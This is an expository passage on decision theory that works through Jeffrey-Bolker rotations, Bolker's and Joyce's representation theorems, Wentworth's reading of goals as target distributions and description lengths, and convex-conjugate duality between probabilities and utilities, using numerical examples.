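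The swapped engineer values the job at 0.5 in both states, whereas the optimist valued it 81 times as much in one state as in the other. She also passes the test that the optimist failed, in which a co-founder would double the original engineer's chance of success to 0.2. The original engineer values joining with the co-founder at 1.8. For the swapped engineer, the co-founder raises the probability of success from 0.53 to 0.71, so joining is worth 0.71 × 0.9, or about 0.64, which is more than the job. Both engineers now join, and we don't have to assign a higher utility to success with a co-founder than to success without one.

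The two also agree after learning any piece of evidence. Schwarz shows that if an agent's basic values stay fixed, then after she learns B, A is as desirable to her as "A and B" was before. Two agents who rank all propositions alike also rank these conjunctions alike, so they still agree after both learn B. If the investor from the earlier example commits, joining is worth about 0.62 to the swapped engineer and the job is still worth 0.5, so she joins, as the original engineer does.

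The oddity is now in the swapped engineer's beliefs. If she takes the job, she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the start-up would have succeeded, compared with a 0.53 chance if she joins it. She treats her own choice as evidence about the market, although the original engineer thought the two were unrelated.

A causal decision theorist would not count that evidence, so the swap can change her choice. After the investor commits, the swapped engineer's overall probability that the market favours the start-up is about 0.47. If she ignores the link with her own choice, joining is worth 0.47 × 0.9, or about 0.42, so she takes the job, while the original engineer joins the start-up. To restore the agreement, we would have to say that she believes joining causes the market to improve.

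### Bolker's theorem

Nesov's swap is one member of a family that the mathematician Ethan Bolker had described in 1966, when he proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. Its axioms concern a set of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the disjunction of any of them. The agent ranks all of these except the contradiction. In Broome's presentation the requirements are, in words:

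- No smallest propositions: the agent can always split a proposition into more specific ones.
- Ordering: she can compare any two propositions, and her preferences are transitive.
- Continuity: if a series of propositions closes in on A, their places in her ranking close in on A's place.
- Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
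- Impartiality: a certain test of whether two propositions are equally likely gives the same answer however she carries it out.

Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom but is much weaker. Independence covers mixtures in any proportions, whereas in Averaging the propositions' own probabilities fix the proportions.

Impartiality concerns how an agent's preferences reveal whether she considers two equally desirable propositions equally likely. Suppose A and B both have desirability 1, and C, which is incompatible with both, has desirability 0 and probability 0.2. If A and B each have probability 0.2, then "A or C" and "B or C" both have desirability 0.5, and she is indifferent between them. If A has probability 0.6 instead, "A or C" rises to 0.75 and she prefers it. The axiom requires this test of whether A and B are equally likely to give the same answer whichever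 third proposition we use, as long as she isn't indifferent between it and A.

Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain Impartiality only by assuming the expected-utility formula that the axioms are supposed to justify, though he adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same defect. Bolker shares some of this unease. In *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998), his slides for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, he compares Impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

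An agent who satisfies the axioms ranks propositions by a ratio Q/P, where P is a probability function. The uniqueness theorem specifies which other pairs would do equally well. They are the mixtures

Q' = aQ + bP and P' = cQ + dP

Replacing Q with P × V gives the rule for probabilities and desirabilities:

P' = P × (cV + d) and V' = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

The four numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive. The difference between two new desirabilities is the difference between the old ones multiplied by ad − bc and divided by two positive numbers, so this condition preserves the ranking. Second, cV + d must be positive for every proposition, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Third, cV + d must equal 1 for the tautology, the proposition that is true in every world, because its probability must stay 1. The swapped engineer is the case where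 a, c and d are all 1/1.95 and b is 0.

If c is 0, the probabilities stay as they were and the formula for V' reduces to the familiar change of unit and zero point. The new freedom comes entirely from c. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, isolates it by setting the tautology's desirability at 0 and keeping some other proposition at 1. Then

P' = P × (1 + cV) and V' = V × (1 + c) / (1 + cV)

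A single number therefore specifies each way of rewriting the agent's probabilities and utilities. These rewritings cannot produce most probability functions, whereas the state-by-state rescaling could produce almost any.

Nesov gives a case where preferences rule out a probability function. Suppose a, b and c are incompatible propositions, and an agent prefers a to b and b to c, but prefers "b or c" to "a or c". She cannot consider all three equally likely, because then the desirability of each disjunction would be a plain average, and she would prefer "a or c". Her preferences make sense if a, b and c have probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 and desirabilities of 3, 2 and 0. Then "a or c" has a desirability of 0.3/0.55, or about 0.55, and "b or c" has a desirability of 0.9/0.9 = 1.

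The formulas also show that the agent's new beliefs come with a new attitude to risk. When c is positive, good propositions become more probable and the desirabilities at the top of the scale move closer together, so she is more optimistic but more cautious about risk. The swapped engineer values success at less than twice as much as the job, while the original engineer valued it at nine times as much. When c is negative, the agent is more pessimistic but more willing to take risks. Risk-neutral probabilities in finance similarly replace dislike of risk with pessimism.

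### Preferences as directions

Scott Garrabrant found a geometric way to present this, which Abram Demski has written up. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin of a graph, with P as its horizontal length and Q as its vertical length. If A and B are incompatible, adding their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". Desirability is Q/P, the arrow's slope, so the agent prefers the proposition whose arrow has the greater slope.

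Multiplying all utilities by a positive number stretches the picture vertically. Adding a constant moves each arrow's tip up or down in proportion to the arrow's probability. Neither operation changes which of two arrows is steeper. We can also rotate the whole picture, which Demski calls a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. The arrows keep their order of steepness, but each has a different horizontal length and so a different probability.

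Demski gives the example of a traveller at a fork in the road who thinks she is equally likely to be in Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to badlands full of bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. She doesn't yet know which way she will go, so each of the four cases has a probability of 0.25.

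To rotate the picture by 30 degrees anticlockwise, we use

P' = P cos 30° − Q sin 30° and Q' = P sin 30° + Q cos 30°

For the golden city, P and Q are both 0.25. The new P is 0.25 × 0.866 − 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.09. The new Q is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.866, or about 0.34. Dividing the unrounded new Q by the unrounded new P gives a desirability of 3.73. The table lists the remaining values.

| Proposition | P before | V before | P after | V after |
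|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.09 | 3.73 |
| Right in Left World (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| Left in Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Right in Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.51 |
| Going left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Going right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The traveller goes left in both descriptions. The new probabilities add up to 0.87 instead of 1, but we can divide every P and Q by this total without affecting any slope.

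Before the rotation, her choice of path told her nothing about which world she was in. Afterwards, the probability that she is in Left World is 0.09/0.37, or about 0.25, if she goes left, and about 0.69 if she goes right. An anticlockwise rotation takes probability away from good propositions and gives it to bad ones. Going left is very good in Left World and bad in Right World, so the rotation makes going left in Left World less likely and going left in Right World more likely. She therefore treats going left as a sign that she is in Right World, because of her tastes and not because of how the roads are laid out.

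Demski says he has no good intuitive account of what such an agent is thinking. He tentatively suggests that she feels less in control, because her choice is tied to which world she is in, but has more at stake in Left World. The gap between the two paths grows from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World (Demski gives 0.9 for the latter, which does not follow from his own figures). More simply, she is a pessimist who likes to gamble. She thinks the golden city is unlikely, but wants it so much that she goes left anyway.

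Some of her beliefs don't change. Left World as a whole still has probability 0.5 once we rescale the total to 1, because its two cases cancel out to a desirability of 0, the same as the tautology's. Any proposition with the tautology's desirability keeps its probability, because cV + d equals 1 for both. The ratio between the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions also stays the same, so if the traveller thinks one of two equally pleasant villages is twice as likely as the other, she thinks so in every description. Her preferences leave open only how likely good things are compared with bad ones.

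### How far the picture can turn

If we keep turning the traveller's picture until it has rotated 45 degrees, the arrow for the golden city points straight up and the city has probability 0. Beyond that its probability is negative, which makes no sense as a degree of belief. If we turn the picture the other way, the badlands reach the same limit at 45 degrees. In Joyce's notation, c has to lie between −1 and 1, and the 30-degree rotation corresponds to a c of about −0.58.

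Now suppose the traveller also considers some very unlikely propositions with desirabilities of 100 and −100, which balance each other out. Their probabilities stay positive only if c lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so the largest rotation is about half a degree. The probabilities of the city, the badlands, the swamp and the village can change by at most 1%. The range is this narrow because the new desirabilities are extreme compared with the original ones. If we instead multiplied all her original desirabilities by 100, the largest angle would shrink just as much, but this only changes the unit, and we could still reach all the same probabilities as before.

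If her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0. Her preferences then determine her probabilities completely, and her utilities up to the choice of unit and zero point. On the graph, some arrows come arbitrarily close to pointing straight up and others to pointing straight down, so the vertical axis is the only line through the origin with every arrow on one side of it. If her desirabilities are bounded, there are several such lines, and any of them could mark where probability is zero. Bolker's slides label the two cases "classic" and "weird" uniqueness.

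Desirabilities must be unbounded in both directions for this to work. If they run from 0 upwards without limit, replacing V with V/(V + 1) puts them all below 1. Broome takes this to show that desirabilities being unbounded in one direction need not mean that anything is extremely desirable, since whether they are unbounded depends on which description we use.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent could have doubly unbounded preferences. The usual objection is the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble that pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory can tolerate unbounded desirabilities because it doesn't allow the gamble to be constructed by attaching chosen probabilities to chosen prizes. Joyce thinks the paradox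 is a compelling reason never to have unbounded desirabilities. Broome also complains that nobody has explained intuitively what unbounded preferences would be like. An agent with doubly unbounded preferences must have no best or worst proposition, but agents with bounded preferences can lack these too. Most agents we would want to describe, including both travellers and engineers, probably have bounded preferences that fit more than one probability function.

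### Is the denominator really a probability?

A commenter on Demski's account suspected that the result was a trick of labelling. You can take any ranking, find numbers that fit it, write each number as a ratio and call the denominator "probability". Other ratios will unsurprisingly fit the same ranking, and we have no reason to think that the denominator was ever a degree of belief.

The first part of this objection underestimates the theorem. Only some rankings come from a ratio of two quantities that both add up over incompatible propositions. For example, if A and B are incompatible, no such ratio fits the preferences of someone who prefers "A or B" to each of A and B. Fitting the preferences also rules out most probability functions, as Nesov's example shows. But the commenter is right that, among the pairs that do fit, the preferences don't determine which denominator represents the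 agent's beliefs.

Demski has defended Jeffrey's framework in the same discussion by comparing it with von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Theirs takes the probabilities as given, so the question of how belief and preference mix never arises. Jeffrey asks the agent only to compare events in the light of what she currently believes. Demski finds this closer to how people think, because comparing two events is fairly easy and comparing complete descriptions of the world is almost impossible. He thinks there is real leeway between probability and preference here, and that it is cheating to exclude it with axioms like Savage's. This is a good defence of Jeffrey's choice of data, but it doesn't give us a reason to call P rather than P' the agent's belief. For that we need information besides her preferences.

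### Adding axioms for belief

Joyce proposes giving the agent a confidence ranking as well as a preference ranking, so that we also know which of two propositions she considers more likely. He argues that we need both because preferences alone don't guarantee that her beliefs make sense. If her preferences are bounded, there are propositions X and Y such that some probability functions that fit her preferences assign X the higher probability and others assign Y the higher probability. For such a pair, she could be more confident of X than of Y and also more confident of not-X than of not-Y without contradicting any of her preferences, even though this breaks the laws of probability.

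Joyce rejects the reply that a rational agent has only the beliefs that her preferences force on her. If that were so, someone with moderate desires would be unable to compare the likelihoods of very good and very bad events, and would gain that ability just by caring more. He gives the example of a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire but can still think that some events are unlikely and that some things are evidence for others.

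Joyce's axioms for confidence come from de Finetti. Under them, the agent can compare any two propositions, her comparisons are transitive, she is more confident of the tautology than of the contradiction, and adding the same alternative to two propositions, when it is incompatible with both, doesn't change which she considers more likely. Villegas proved in 1964 that if her ranking of propositions is also continuous and has no smallest propositions, exactly one probability function fits it.

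The two rankings must then agree. Under one of Joyce's linking conditions, if the agent's preferences reveal that she treats X as at least as likely as Y, by a test like the one behind Impartiality, her confidence ranking must put X at least as high as Y. The other condition requires the propositions she gives no chance to be the same ones that make no difference to her preferences. Joyce proves that an agent who meets all these conditions has exactly one probability function, together with a desirability function that fits her preferences.

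A single judgment that two propositions are equally likely can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the traveller tells us she considers the golden city and the badlands equally likely. Their desirabilities are 1 and −1, so in any other description their probabilities are 0.25 × (1 + c) and 0.25 × (1 − c). These are equal only when c is 0, so her statement rules out every rotation. The same is true of any agent who satisfies Bolker's axioms and considers two propositions equally likely but not equally desirable.

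Joyce had developed the idea further in the chapter *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* of his 1999 book, where the agent also has beliefs and preferences under various suppositions. He again obtains a single probability function, and a utility function that is unique up to its unit and zero point. The theorem covers both evidential and causal decision theory, which differ only in the kind of supposition they use to evaluate an act.

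Joyce argues that theories which extract unique beliefs from preferences alone do no better, because they have to assume an implausibly rich set of options. One such theory requires acts that can compensate for any outcome, including an act whose performance would leave the agent indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Asking the traveller to say which of two things she considers more likely seems a small demand by comparison. But in answering she reports her opinion, and an observer who could only watch her choose between propositions would still not know which mixture of probability and utility was hers.

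## Can a goal be written as a prediction?

For any goal over a finite list of outcomes, we can write down a probability distribution that ranks every act exactly as the goal does. This turns only the utility function into probabilities and leaves the agent's beliefs as they are, whereas the rotation in Jeffrey's theory blended the agent's probabilities with its desirabilities. Calling the result a prediction is more contentious, because the agent need not expect outcomes to follow that distribution.

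### From utilities to a target distribution

Suppose a chess player gives a win a utility of 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. To turn these numbers into a target distribution P*, choose any positive number b and set

P*(x) = exp(b × u(x)) / Z

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x, exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of exp(b × u(x)) over all the outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With b = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the target is 0.665 for a win, 0.245 for a draw and 0.090 for a loss.

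When a goal is written as a prediction, each extra unit of utility multiplies an outcome's probability by the same factor. A commenter on Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018) gives the example of wanting paperclips. Each extra paperclip might make a possible world 10% more likely if you want them a little, or twice as likely if you want them a lot.

Taking logarithms gives

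−ln P*(x) = ln Z − b × u(x)

The left side is the length of an efficient codeword for x, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Now suppose an act leads to each outcome with probability Q(x). Averaging both sides over Q gives

cross-entropy from Q to P* = ln Z − b × (expected utility of the act)

Since ln Z is the same for every act, the act with the lowest cross-entropy is the one with the highest expected utility.

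Suppose the player can choose between a weak opponent she is sure to beat and a stronger one against whom her probability of winning is 0.7, of drawing 0.2 and of losing 0.1.

| Opponent | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected utility | Cross-entropy to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Strong | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.81 |

The weak opponent is better by 0.4 on both measures. With b = 2, the cross-entropy gap would be 0.8, but she would make the same choice.

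As with relative entropy, the order of the two distributions matters. Another commenter on Alexander's post imagines two states, one very slightly better than the other, so that the target gives them almost equal probability. One action brings about the better state 99% of the time and the other 50% of the time. If we swap the distributions, so that outcomes come from the target and the code is built for the action's results, the cross-entropies are 2.31 for the first action and 0.69 for the second. An agent minimising the swapped cross-entropy would choose the second action, which is worse.

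We can also convert probabilities to utilities by setting u(x) equal to ln P*(x). *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines an agent's "epistemic utility" this way. An outcome with probability zero then has a utility of minus infinity. When we convert finite utilities to probabilities, exp(b × u) is never zero, so even the least preferred outcome has some probability in the target.

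### Making the world cheap to describe

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, 2021) uses this formula to define optimisation as changing something so that it takes fewer bits to describe in a fixed code. Wentworth gives the example of building a house. Suppose a model assigns a high probability to there being a house on the site. In an efficient code for that model, worlds with a house get short codewords and worlds with piles of lumber get long ones. A builder who turns the lumber into a house therefore reduces the number of bits needed to describe the world in that code.

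Optimised worlds need not be simple. One reader asked about someone who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible. Each extra hole increases the number of possible arrangements, so the wall becomes harder to describe. Wentworth replied that the code for this goal should give long codewords to walls with many holes and even longer ones to smooth walls.

The number of arrangements also affects the target distribution. Suppose we distinguish ten ways for the chess player to lose, all with utility 0. The exponentials now total 7.39 + 2.72 + 10 = 20.11. The target assigns probability 0.37 to a win and 0.05 to each kind of loss, so losing has a total probability of 0.50, more than winning. Each specific outcome still has a higher probability than any worse one, but a group of worse outcomes can have a higher total probability than a better outcome. The player's choices don't change, because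 the formula for cross-entropy holds however finely we divide the outcomes.

### Winning every game or matching the target

Cross-entropy is the entropy of the results plus their relative entropy from the target. Wentworth reads the two parts as two aims, making the world more predictable and making it resemble the target. (Leon Lang points out in a review that Wentworth's post mistakenly swaps the distributions in the relative entropy.) An agent that pursues both aims maximises expected utility, but one that pursues only the second does not.

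A sure win has no entropy, so its relative entropy is the same as its cross-entropy, 0.41. The results against the strong opponent have an entropy of 0.802, so their relative entropy is 0.808 − 0.802, or about 0.006. A player who minimises relative entropy therefore chooses the strong opponent. Her expected utility is lower, but winning 70% of games and losing 10% is much closer to the target than winning every game.

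The contrast is sharper if she can choose any distribution of results. She minimises cross-entropy by winning every game, since the target only records that wins are best. She minimises relative entropy by winning 66.5% of her games, drawing 24.5% and losing 9%, throwing games if necessary, which gives her an expected utility of 1.58 instead of 2. This might suit a tutor who wants a pupil to find the games believable, but it is a strange policy for someone who prefers winning.

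Wentworth argues that we can often ignore the difference, because minimising relative entropy is the same as minimising cross-entropy when an agent can't change the entropy of the results. When the agent can change it, he adds variables to the description to make the entropy constant. Suppose the strong opponent's form on the day determines the result. The player wins if he has an off day (probability 0.7), draws if he has an average day (0.2) and loses if he has a good day (0.1). We now include his form in the description even if she plays someone else, and the target gives the three kinds of day equal probability. The entropy is then 0.80 for both options. The relative entropy is 0.70 for the weak opponent and 1.10 for the strong one, so she goes back to choosing the sure win.

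The device works, but minimising relative entropy is a well-defined goal only once we have decided what to include in the description. Including a stranger's form changed which opponent she should play, even though the games and her tastes stayed the same.

### One utility function, many target distributions

The choice of b is arbitrary as far as preferences go. For the chess player's utilities, different values give very different targets.

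| b | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

You can move between rows by raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, squaring the probabilities in the second row and rescaling them gives the third. All four rows represent the same preferences, so a single utility function corresponds to a family of target distributions.

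Whether b affects behaviour depends on what the agent minimises. An agent that minimises relative entropy maximises

expected utility + (entropy of the results) / b

Each nat of entropy is therefore worth 1/b units of utility. For the engineer, success has a utility of 9, failure 0 and the safe job 1. The outcome of joining the start-up has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and the outcome of taking the safe job has none.

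| Objective | b | Joining | Job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | any | 0.9 | 1 | Job |
| Lowest cross-entropy | 1 | 8.10 | 8.00 | Job |
| Lowest cross-entropy | 10 | 81.00 | 80.00 | Job |
| Lowest relative entropy | 1 | 7.78 | 8.00 | Start-up |
| Lowest relative entropy | 10 | 80.67 | 80.00 | Job |

An engineer who minimises relative entropy joins the start-up whenever b is below 3.25. Multiplying all her utilities by 4 has the same effect as multiplying b by 4, so it can change her decision. The same multiplication would not change an expected-utility maximiser's decision, because it only changes the unit of utility. To predict the behaviour of an agent that minimises relative entropy, we need to know its preferences and how concentrated its target is.

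Eli Sennesh counts this as an advantage of free-energy models, the family of theories that includes active inference. Once we specify how concentrated the target is, these models also determine how the agent should trade off exploiting what it knows against exploring. Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) also combines utility with information, in a "free utility" that accounts for the computation an agent needs to work out its best action. These can be good reasons to add an entropy term, but the term is an extra assumption about the agent that doesn't follow from its utility function.

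### When the probabilities do not add up

The translation needs Z to be finite. Z is always finite when the list of outcomes is finite, but Daniel Kokotajlo asked Wentworth about goals with no best outcome, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If each paperclip adds 1 to utility, the exponentials keep growing and their sum, Z, is infinite. The translation also fails for an agent that is indifferent among infinitely many outcomes, because they can't all have the same positive probability.

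Utilities that fall without limit are easier to handle. If n accidents have a utility of −n, the sum is finite for every positive b. If utilities fall more slowly, the sum may be finite only when b is large enough. For example, if outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outcome n has utility −ln n, the target is proportional to 1/n^b and the sum is finite only if b is greater than 1.

For paperclips, Wentworth caps the number and then raises the cap. In an example where each paperclip doubles a world's probability and the agent can make at most 9, a world with 9 paperclips takes about 1 bit to describe and a world with none takes about 10. If the agent can make at most 99, these worlds take about 91 and 100 bits. Every description gets longer as the cap rises, but the difference between these two stays at 9 bits. We can therefore drop the part that grows and count only the difference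 in bits between worlds.

This is enough to rank acts whose expected utilities are finite, but P* is no longer a probability distribution, and no actual code has these lengths. A codeword can't have fewer than zero bits. If each extra paperclip shortened the codeword by at least one bit, and a world with no paperclips had a 100-bit codeword, the code could cover at most 100 extra paperclips. For goals without an upper limit, "description length" is therefore a metaphor for relative utility.

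### Is this only a new name for a utility function?

One objection is that P* is not what the agent expects. With b = 1, the engineer's target gives success a probability of 0.9995. She believes success has a probability of 0.1 if she joins the start-up, and since she is going to take the job, she doesn't expect it at all. She also can't choose between the start-up and the job from the target alone, because she needs her world model to predict what each act would lead to. Writing her goal as P* replaces the utility column of her table but leaves the probability columns unchanged.

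Wentworth accepts much of this. When a reader treated P* as the agent's model of the world, Wentworth replied that neither distribution in his post is really the optimiser's own model. Q describes what an observer expects to happen, and P* describes where the world is heading. There may not be a separate optimiser. If there is one, he thinks it can shorten the description only so far unless its actions depend on its surroundings, which requires it to have knowledge and a model of its own.

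*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) shows what happens when we let the target influence beliefs. It puts an agent's beliefs and goals into one probabilistic model and has the agent reduce the conflict between them. If the agent holds its beliefs with unlimited confidence, reducing the conflict amounts to maximising expected utility. If its confidence is limited, it can also reduce the conflict by changing its beliefs. If the engineer gave equal weight to her beliefs and her goal, she would raise her estimate of the probability of success from 0.1 to about 0.999 and join the start-up. To prevent this wishful thinking, we have to keep the two distributions separate.

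Lang notes that the same cross-entropy can represent learning. If the results are fixed and the agent adjusts P, the best choice of P is an accurate forecast, whereas if P is fixed and the agent adjusts the results, the best choice is whatever outcome P makes most likely. These are the two directions of fit that distinguish beliefs from desires, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar duality between perception and action. So the formula alone doesn't determine whether P is a belief or a goal. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* conflates the two. Its example is a hungry agent that assigns a higher probability to finding food, yet it also says that maximising expected epistemic utility encourages accurate forecasts. If hunger raises the agent's probability above the true frequency, its forecasts become less accurate and it loses expected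 epistemic utility.

Wentworth thinks the new description still adds something. A commenter called localdeity had objected that optimising reduces description length only in a "degenerate sense". In a world with 2^100 possible states, someone might dislike a random quarter of them and like the rest. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so satisfying this person shortens the description by less than half a bit, however strongly they feel. Wentworth replied that the reduction should be small, because the goal is easy to satisfy and interferes with very few other goals. Utilities have no natural unit, but measuring in bits lets us judge whether a change is large or small.

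This reply doesn't account for b. If liked states have a utility of 1 and disliked states 0, then with b = 1 a liked state takes 99.75 bits to encode and a disliked one takes 101.19. As b grows, the length for a liked state approaches 99.58 bits, while the length for a disliked state grows without limit. So the number of bits saved by moving from a disliked state to a liked one is as arbitrary as the unit of utility, unless something besides preferences fixes b.

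Even with b fixed, bits don't measure effort. Localdeity imagines ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. Filling the top row and filling the bottom row each single out one arrangement of the rocks, but the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth answered that the extra energy could have been used to shorten the description of something else, so we should include the rest of the world in the description. That may be right, but then the bits saved on the rocks alone indicate only how specific the goal is.

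Translating a goal into a prediction is more clearly useful in computation. The first commenter on Alexander's post points out that the same algorithms can search for a good explanation of data or for a plan that achieves a goal, and that people working on AI sometimes use this. He calls the connection "a bit deeper than it sounds but not that deep", which seems true of the translation too.

### Other ways of turning goals into distributions

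Adele Lopez suggested that Wentworth's result gives an intuitive explanation of the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. Alex Mennen replied that he couldn't see the connection, because the rotation starts from the agent's beliefs and multiplies them by utility, while Wentworth's target doesn't depend on beliefs. The engineer's case supports him. If she learns that the chance of success is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the probability P of joining and succeeding doubles, and so does the product of P and desirability, which the rotation mixes with P. Her target distribution stays the same because it depends only on the utilities 9, 0 and 1.

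The August 2026 essay *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* says that a recent paper has generalised Wentworth's link. This is probably Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, which cites his post. In their version, an outcome is a whole history of states and actions, and its utility can be the sum of its rewards. Adding rewards multiplies their exponentials, so if the chess player's match has two games, her target probability for winning both is 0.665 × 0.665, or about 0.44. As before, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy has the highest expected total reward.

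Rosas and colleagues use the name "object duality" for both this translation and the rotation, because expected utility treats probabilities and utilities symmetrically. They give a separate formula for each, which is consistent with Mennen's point. They also describe a swap that needs no exponentials. If no utility is negative, we can divide the utilities by their total and treat the results as probabilities. The chess player's utilities become 2/3 for a win, 1/3 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Her expected utility is then three times the chance that a result drawn from this distribution matches the result of her game. Against the strong opponent, that is 3 × (0.7 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3) = 1.6.

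Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility–Probability Duality*, use a different method for outcomes that run from worse to better. They rescale the utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so that a loss is worth 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. Numbers that rise from 0 to 1 have the same form as a cumulative probability, the chance that some quantity is no higher than a given level. Other theorists they cite treat the utilities as actual probabilities of this kind, where the quantity is a random standard that the outcome has to meet. If the player needs a win half the time and at least a draw the other half, her chance of meeting the standard against the strong opponent is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is her expected utility on the new scale. For Abbas and Matheson, the 0.5 for a draw means that she would be indifferent between a guaranteed draw and an even chance of winning or losing, and they don't treat the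 rescaled utility as a belief about anything.

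## In what mathematical sense are probabilities and utilities dual?

Probabilities and utilities are dual in much the way that quantities and prices are. A shopping list and a price list together determine a bill, though a price is not a kind of quantity. Similarly, a probability distribution p and a utility function u together determine an expected utility, which we can write as

⟨p, u⟩ = Σ p(x) × u(x)

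Expected utility pairs a probability distribution with a utility function and is linear in each. Mixing two distributions half and half gives an expected utility halfway between theirs, and adding two utility functions adds their expected utilities. The dual space of a vector space is the set of linear functions on it. Each utility function defines a linear function on distributions, and vice versa.

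We can recover an outcome's utility or its probability by choosing the right pairing. Pairing the chess player's utility function with a distribution that makes a win certain gives 2, her utility for a win. Pairing the distribution of her results against the strong opponent with a utility function that is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise gives 0.7, her probability of winning.

The pairing can combine any distribution with any utility function, just as any price list can go with any shopping list. The theorems that link a particular distribution to a particular utility function use convex conjugates.

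### Convex conjugates

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Suppose a workshop spends f(x) = x² dollars to make x tables. If tables sell for p dollars each, the most profit it can make is

f*(p) = max over x of [p × x − f(x)]

The function f* is the convex conjugate of f. At a price of $6 per table, the workshop should make 3 tables, which bring in $18 and cost $9, for a profit of $9. Making 2 or 4 would earn only $8. The workshop's best profit at any price p is f*(p) = p²/4.

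Someone who knows only these profits can work out the costs. At every price, the best profit is at least what the workshop would earn from 3 tables, so 3 tables must cost at least 3p − f*(p). At prices of $4, $6 and $8 this lower bound is $8, $9 and $8. The highest bound is the true cost, because $6 is the price at which 3 tables is the best output. The same formula therefore works in reverse:

f(x) = max over p of [p × x − f*(p)]

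On a graph, prices are slopes. *Convex Duality* explains that the line with slope p and intercept −f*(p) touches the graph of f at one point and lies below it everywhere else. A list of these slopes and intercepts therefore contains the same information as a list of the points on the graph.

The method fails if the costs aren't convex. Suppose making no tables costs nothing, making one costs $3 and making two costs $4. No price makes one table the best output, since the workshop should make none if the price is below $2 and two if it is above. The highest lower bound on the cost of one table is $2, so conjugating twice replaces the actual cost of $3 with the value on the straight line between the costs of none and two. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, conjugating twice returns the original function if it is convex, finite somewhere and never minus infinity, and if its value at a point never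 jumps above its values nearby.

*Enrichment and the Legendre–Fenchel Transform I* (Willerton, 2014) describes conjugation as a duality between convex functions on a vector space and convex functions on its dual space. Physicists use conjugation to switch between two formulations of mechanics. *A Characterization of the Concept of Duality* (Artstein-Avidan and Milman, 2007) shows that if a rule for transforming these convex functions undoes itself when applied twice and turns larger functions into smaller ones, it must be conjugation up to linear terms.

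### What an agent can bring about

*Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* applies conjugation to agents, building on a proposal by Roy Fox. Fox describes an agent's capabilities by the set of outcome distributions it can bring about, called its capability space. This approach doesn't need to start from preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern do, or from a utility function, as Wentworth does.

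Suppose a pilot can seed clouds over a valley. Rain has a probability of 0.2 if she stays on the ground and 0.7 if she flies. She can reach any probability in between by randomizing between the two, so flying with probability 0.5 gives 0.45. Her capability space K contains every distribution in which rain has a probability from 0.2 to 0.7.

For an agent that acts repeatedly, an outcome is a whole history of the environment. At each step, the policy gives a probability for each action, and the environment gives a probability for what follows. Multiplying these probabilities along a history and summing over the possible actions gives the probability of that history. Limits on information, computation, memory or training may restrict which policies the agent can use.

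The definition assumes that the agent can choose any available policy and that it can mix its options, which makes K convex. It also assumes that K is closed, meaning that if the agent can get arbitrarily close to a distribution, it can also reach it.

To take a conjugate we need a function, so let I(p) be 0 if p is in K and infinity if it isn't. This indicator function works like a cost, with reachable distributions free and all others unaffordable. Its conjugate is

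h(u) = max over p of [⟨p, u⟩ − I(p)] = max over p in K of ⟨p, u⟩

The indicator function is infinite outside K, so the maximum is always in K, and h(u) is the best expected utility the agent could achieve if u were its utility function. Because K is closed and convex, the conjugate of h is the indicator function again. A distribution p is therefore in K exactly when ⟨p, u⟩ ≤ h(u) for every utility function u.

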